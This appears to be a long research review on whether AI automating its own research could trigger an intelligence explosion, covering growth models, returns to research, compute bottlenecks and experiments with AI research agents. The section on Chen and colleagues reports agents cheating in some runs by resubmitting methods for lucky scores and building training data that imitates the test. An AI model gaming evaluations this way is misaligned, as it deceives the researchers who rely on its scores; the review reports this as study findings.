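Solomonoff's series of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on meets both conditions, since the times add up to four years and computing speed keeps doubling. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to double each time. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on, the generation times add up to about 3.3 years. If the machines are only 2, 3, 4 and so on times as fast, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

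Whether a process reaches a mathematical singularity has little to do with how fast it grows over any practical period. One of Ord's examples multiplies A by 2^A in every round, while the rounds shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first round's length. The rounds do not shrink fast enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month, A has 620 digits after little more than two months. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 months, but in the first 50 months it grows by only about 69.

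Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades.

Growth would still be very fast if generations had a minimum length. Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and every later one takes a month. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. During the fifth year, their speed increases by a further factor of 4,096.

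If each round improves AI by a roughly constant proportion, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually growth slows and capability levels off.

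An intelligence explosion might level off well short of perfect reasoning. The limit could be the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or a lack of training data in some fields. Two explosions that began with different technologies might therefore end at different levels.

The generation time also limits how much developers can gain by spending more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from models of populations and epidemics. Here the number is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the fraction of the benefit that survives testing and integration into the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

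In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most half per cycle, doubling about every ten months at the fastest. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number would raise that limit.

### How feedback loops combine

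A better algorithm leads to more research only if it makes AI more capable and the more capable AI is useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its overall strength.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5 per cent. The feedback loop through capability then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, this adds 0.5 and brings the total to 0.9, just below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If the effect of capability on algorithmic progress rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the total rises to 1.06 and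 progress accelerates.

This method avoids part of Chalmers's problem with scales of intelligence. If researchers squared every capability score, the elasticity of the link into capability would double and the elasticity of the link out of it would halve, so the strength of the loop would still be 0.4. Researchers can therefore test whether algorithmic progress will accelerate without agreeing on the correct scale, although they still need some way to measure capability.

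A shortage of just one input, such as human judgment or computing power for experiments, could stop more capable AI from speeding up research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider algorithms that only help in large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 1,000 units, capability can never exceed 1 million, however good the algorithms become.

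They chose this example because Gundlach and colleagues had found that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited large-scale training. But developers may have looked for such algorithms because their computing power was growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped growing.

Links in the feedback loop can also weaken during an acceleration. In the earlier example of a training run, AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes. At first, making that process 1 per cent more efficient makes the whole run about 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the process is nine times as efficient as the other, the same improvement makes the whole run only about 0.1 per cent more efficient. The loop is then four-fifths weaker, and this kind of weakening ends a temporary growth spurt.

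Better algorithms could also start to contribute less to broad capability. Full AGI would have reached human level in every kind of intellectual work, but it could then become vastly superhuman at designing algorithms while improving only slowly at diplomacy or management.

Other loops run through the economy. A company with better AI earns more money, buys more chips and data, and uses them to train still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, even if AI didn't help find new algorithms, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

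Self-improvement loops that are too weak to sustain an acceleration alone may sustain one together. Suppose two AI companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 in Burtsev's model, which is too low. If each company's improvements also help its rival, with a strength of 0.4, the combined number is 1.1, which is high enough. Companies could pass on improvements by publishing research, sharing software or losing staff to competitors.

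*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Ord's point about generation time applies to that date, since real feedback takes time. But the simulation shows that a small amount of automation outside software could matter a great deal.

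It is less clear how much automating research could achieve by itself. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI that can do essentially all work, and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops rated most likely to keep accelerating depend on factories, but would take longer to get going.

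### Weak links

The strongest case for slow growth comes from models in which every task is necessary and none can easily replace another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, an abundance of one input cannot make up for a severe shortage of another, so the scarce inputs, or "weak links", limit output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

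Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American economic history. They found that machines' productivity at particular tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

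Their projections are modest by the standards of the AI industry. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in less than six years.

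Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Neither reply denies that weak links exist, and the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the tasks that still need people. A model fitted to past automation can predict that pace only if future automation proceeds in a similar way.

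Tadepalli's model of AI research shows why this speed matters so much. AI can do some research tasks and the rest need humans, who can concentrate on those tasks once AI has taken over the others. The remaining human tasks always limit research output, but the limit rises steeply as their number falls. If AI labour were unlimited and σ were 0.61, his central value, automating half of the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, automating 90 per cent at most about 370-fold, and automating 99 per cent at most about 130,000-fold.

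An explosion can therefore occur without AI automating every task, but the share that only humans can do must shrink fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, that share must fall by at least about a fifth each time AI technology doubles. AI must also become more efficient, because otherwise developers would spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, very fast progress on one of these requirements cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

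Full AGI could, by definition, do every intellectual task in AI research that humans can. An explosion would still depend on whether gains in efficiency outpace the difficulty of finding ideas, and on any shortage of physical inputs. Tadepalli's model omits the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether that need would hold back an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts cover the whole economy, which also depends on factories, transport and many kinds of manual work, so AI capability could rise very quickly while economic output grew slowly. Slow growth would not necessarily mean safety. Jones points out that damaging a single link can disable a whole chain, so someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system.

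### Reading the growth curve

As with chess ratings, the same AI progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on a logarithmic one. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity is more robust to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Switching between these scales therefore cannot create or remove a singularity, though it can change whether the growth before it looks faster than exponential.

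However, some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that makes one mistake in every 10 tasks is 90 per cent reliable, and one that makes one mistake in every 100 is 99 per cent reliable. If an AI stops making mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, which was first described using mathematics that gave infinite values there. Physicists later established that these values came from the choice of coordinates.

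The same problem affects a popular measure of AI progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. An AI with an infinite "time horizon" could reliably do tasks of any length, provided they were of the kind in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Efficiency has a similar limitation, since even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods work well in fields with no clear way to score an answer.

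Even with a good measure, a finite set of observations cannot show whether a singularity is coming unless people assume a particular form for the growth function. Suppose AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. Growth is speeding up, and under the Jones equation capability would have to reach infinity at some date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, capability will always remain finite. A process that is now slowing down could also speed up later and reach infinity. Ord's conditions concern the entire future course of growth, which nobody can observe in advance.

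Ord still treats an observed elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. But the difference between a model with a singularity and one without may be too small to detect. In the table above, the second doubling takes 3.7 months if β is 0.5 and 4.3 months if it is 0.7. Current measures of AI capability are much too rough to detect that gap of about 17 days reliably.

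Fast progress is not a reliable sign of self-amplifying growth either. Burtsev points out that a large increase in computing power or staff can produce rapid gains even when the effects of each improvement are fading, while a self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary progress. He recommends estimating the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over several development cycles. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling, the fastest kinds of growth would become much less likely, regardless of capability scores.

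## Measured returns to research effort

In the Jones equation, AI that does its own research keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. Researchers can't observe either number directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from how fast a technology has improved and how fast the research behind it has grown. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With a fixed amount of computing power, self-improvement speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

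### Estimating returns from past growth

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the measure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same computers can run two AGIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers per doubling more than doubles each time.

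Researchers estimate the returns for a real technology by dividing the growth rate of its efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using logarithms for both. This works when efficiency has grown steadily, because rising effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. If efficiency triples every year, the returns are 1 when effort also triples and 2 when effort grows by only 73 per cent a year.

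Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors and found, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, that steady progress took an ever-increasing amount of research. The returns could still be above 1. Chip research has become much harder, yet Davidson estimated in an earlier report that the returns were about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Forethought cautions that these figures may be somewhat too high, but they would have to be very wrong for the true returns to be below 1.

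### Estimates for software

The table below shows estimates for several kinds of software, where self-improvement could be fastest. The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and the language model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025). The others are from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Returns to research | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
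| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

Language models are the most relevant field, and their range of measured returns lies just above 1. The ranges for chess and image recognition include 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. This measure leaves out any change in the researchers' average ability and the rapid growth in the computing power they used.

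Forethought adjusts these figures to account for gains they leave out. Combining better training methods with later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, might double the returns. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double them again. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to change whether the estimate implies that progress would accelerate.

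Returns slightly below 1 would still allow fast progress for a while. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency in the first month after AI takes over the research. If the returns are 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, and efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If the returns are 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

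Tadepalli looks at the efficiency of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can support. He estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns to research effort of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 56 per cent of his simulations, the returns exceed 1. Full AGI would already meet his model's other requirement, which concerns how quickly AI takes over research tasks. He warns against reading such percentages as probabilities, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

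The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If computing power made up half of research effort and grew at that rate, Tadepalli's estimate of the returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. Efficiency growth is even less certain. In his simulations, 85 per cent of the cases in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with none in the slowest fifth.

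According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Both findings make an explosion less likely, but neither rules one out, for the same reason that the history of computer chips does not.

### Whether today's feedback loop is strong enough

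High returns to research effort are not enough for a singularity if better AI adds little to that effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort each improvement in AI would have to add. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Across past models, a 1 per cent increase in training compute went with an increase of about 0.065 points in the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so one more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency 6.5. Efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so they put the returns to research at 1, meaning that 15 per cent more efficiency takes about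 15 per cent more effort. Progress can keep accelerating itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than that.

Figures from the AI company Anthropic allow a rough comparison. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using its models. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, so the feedback loop has only about 56 per cent of the strength it needs.

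This conclusion is sensitive to the returns. If they are 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent per point, so 9 per cent is enough. If they are 0.5, the threshold doubles to about 31 per cent. The next table applies the same method to five estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collected. It assumes research effort triples every year and uses the full fourfold gain. Acceleration requires a loop strength above 1.

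| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Returns to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| All AI software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| All AI software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

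Only the highest estimate implies acceleration. However, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is slightly above the break-even return of about 1.8.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic's employees were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the result very likely an overestimate. Staff are also only one input to research. One study found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, even a true fourfold gain in its productivity would raise total effort by only about 60 per cent. That is less than 3 per cent per ECI point, and the loop would have to become about five times stronger.

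In a guest post for Noahpinion in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, mainly because AI research faces diminishing returns at every step. Giving labour a weight of one-third closes most of the gap between his range and the factor of 1.8 above. With that weight, a fourfold productivity gain implies a factor of about 5, and a twofold gain implies about 11. Naam may have reached his range by another route, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on converting employees' productivity into total research effort.

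However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Suppose the first 8 points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last 8 supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have added about 15 per cent, almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

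OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI that writes code had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the returns are lower than assumed in the calibration.

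### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company with millions of them might not have enough for all. Whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set one off.

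One study estimated how easily computing power can replace researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured this as an elasticity, which is how much computing power per researcher rises when researchers become more expensive relative to computing power. In the basic model the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of researchers went with about 2.6 per cent more computing power per researcher. On that estimate, computing power would not be a strict limit on research.

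A second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Computing power became cheaper, but the cost of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity under this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers add nothing without more experiments.

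The data cannot show which model is right. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, although that number is a central input to the second model. The basic model's result is also fragile, since its estimated elasticity fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

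The disagreement is largely about how big experiments have to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so researchers could run more of them on the same hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this would not help, because the same algorithms would also make the leading AI models more powerful, and experiments would have to grow to match.

Researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the number of useful experiments only once and doesn't remove the ceiling. To get past it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, or find improvements that don't need large experiments. Forethought suggests that better prompts and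 fine-tuning could be such improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that progress is also limited by the training compute that new algorithms need to be useful. They estimate that gains from pretraining algorithms have been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for models at the largest scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If computing power stopped growing, progress might therefore be slower than the historical average suggests, unless researchers turned to other kinds of algorithm.

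The assumption of fixed hardware is deliberately strict. Companies would probably keep adding chips after reaching full AGI, which would ease both limits. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about the limit on experiments, which is to ask managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

### From human researchers to full AGI

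Almost all these estimates describe research by people, whose numbers grew gradually. Even at the leading AI companies, staff numbers have only doubled or tripled each year. Full AGI could increase the research workforce a hundredfold almost at once. Data from steady growth show only the ratio of λ to β, so returns of 1.2 could mean that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, or that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25. A hundredfold increase in effort would at first make progress about 16 times faster if λ is 0.6, but only about 4 times faster if λ is 0.3.

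Adding more AI researchers may also not make research better. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many AI agents in parallel solves more problems but helps much less with harder ones. In the experiments he cites, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. But these experiments used today's models, and full AGI might be better at dividing up work.

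AGI could also exceed what the human record suggests, because its successors may be smarter as well as more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. With returns of 1, the loop would sustain itself at the 30 per cent figure if just over half of research spending went on running AI researchers, but at 15 per cent it would fall just short even if all of it did. This calculation leaves out any gain from companies finding ways to run each AI more cheaply. The data behind the range are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks.

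Forethought expects the returns to research effort to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a given amount of hardware can do. Like Chalmers, it doubts that those limits are close to the human level. If full AGI arrives earlier, human researchers will have made fewer of the possible improvements, so the returns are more likely to be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

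## Experiments and company records of AI doing AI research

Experiments that give research tasks to AI agents provide more direct evidence than the record of human research. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan work and carry it out with tools such as a code editor. AI companies also record how much of their own research AI now does. Agents are already good at the engineering side of AI research and at any problem where a computer can score the answer, but they are much weaker at problems where someone has to judge whether a result is worth having.

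### Research with an automatic score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong.

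Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitoring AI approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and code before they tried again, and continued for up to 48 hours.

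A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raised a model from 60 to 90 out of 100, the method scored 75 per cent. The experimenters combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that showed no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

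For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, agents that optimized only one benchmark did not find a method that worked more generally, so the result depended on people choosing several good benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to pull ahead. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates performance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation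 of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above the average.

The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for training. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. At these prices, agents could speed up research of this kind even if their ideas were no better than people's, because a company could afford to test many more ideas.

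Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that they needed little guidance on these problems. But people had already chosen which failures to study and how to measure them. The experimenters detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test.

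In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, agents outperformed people by an even larger margin. The task was to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance normally lost this way, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, agents also completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum on that benchmark. On both benchmarks, the agent works towards a result that already exists.

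### Research without an automatic score

Testing whether an agent can answer a new question is harder, because no program can score the answer. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. The company Sakana entered three in a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But peer review is unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

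In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

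Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents gave up on these ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist, a conclusion the grader called "a huge leap".

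The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Unlike the first agent, this one spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It worked with more realistic data than the first agent, but it made no novel contribution either.

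Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A software fault forced the first two agents to restart several times. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why agents abandoned ideas so early or ignored instructions about paper length.

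In one respect, the agents did better than most of the team expected. Before seeing the results, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

Stronger models might already get better results. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of another, Claude Fable 5, to do advanced AI research. Their results therefore describe some of the leading models of mid-2026 and do not establish the limit of what AI could do at the time.

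### How much AI speeds up researchers

Agents that cannot complete a research project alone may still help people finish one sooner. The best-known test of this is a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

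As a measure of AI, the trial is now mainly of historical interest because agents have improved so much since then. It is still a useful warning about relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR began a second study but had trouble repeating the comparison. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes it look less useful than it is. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone works on four tasks at the same time and finishes them all in two hours, the time spent on each task no longer measures their productivity.

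Another difficulty is that people choose different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people used to do, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a set of charts that would have taken a researcher a week. If the researcher would never have spent a week on them, the fortyfold speed-up may add very little to the research.

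Company surveys suggest large gains but share the weakness that METR's trial exposed. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. The previous section's estimate of the feedback loop's strength uses this figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

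OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff would achieve as much as the full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If doubling a team less than doubles its output, the implied gain is smaller, at about 1.4-fold with λ at 0.6. These figures are far below Anthropic's fourfold, although the companies asked different questions about different models. Researchers may also value colleagues for reasons that a three-month trade does not capture.

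The amount of code written is also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers now each produce about eight times as much code as before, but the real productivity gain is unclear, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* points out. People still have to review the code, and review has become the bottleneck as the amount of code grows.

Cost also matters. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to show when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. The models in the study were soon outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26 per cent fewer steps on average for similar performance. Fewer steps usually mean a lower cost, so a newer model could compete with people on longer tasks.

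In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The median rate would total $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but using agents at this scale is a substantial research expense even before they can replace a researcher.

### Company measures of automation

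Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development AI does. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

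Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

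Anthropic compiled the figures from internal messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them. The ratings may be fair, but outsiders cannot easily check them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies, which provides some independent support but does not confirm the 26 per cent.

Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research had become. Suppose the shares refer to the time people used to spend on each kind of work: 26 per cent on work that AI now leads, 64 per cent on work on which it collaborates and 10 per cent on the rest. If leading saves 90 per cent of the human time and collaborating saves half, the staff can do the same work about 2.2 times as fast. If collaborating saves only 10 per cent, the index is the same but they are about 1.4 times as fast.

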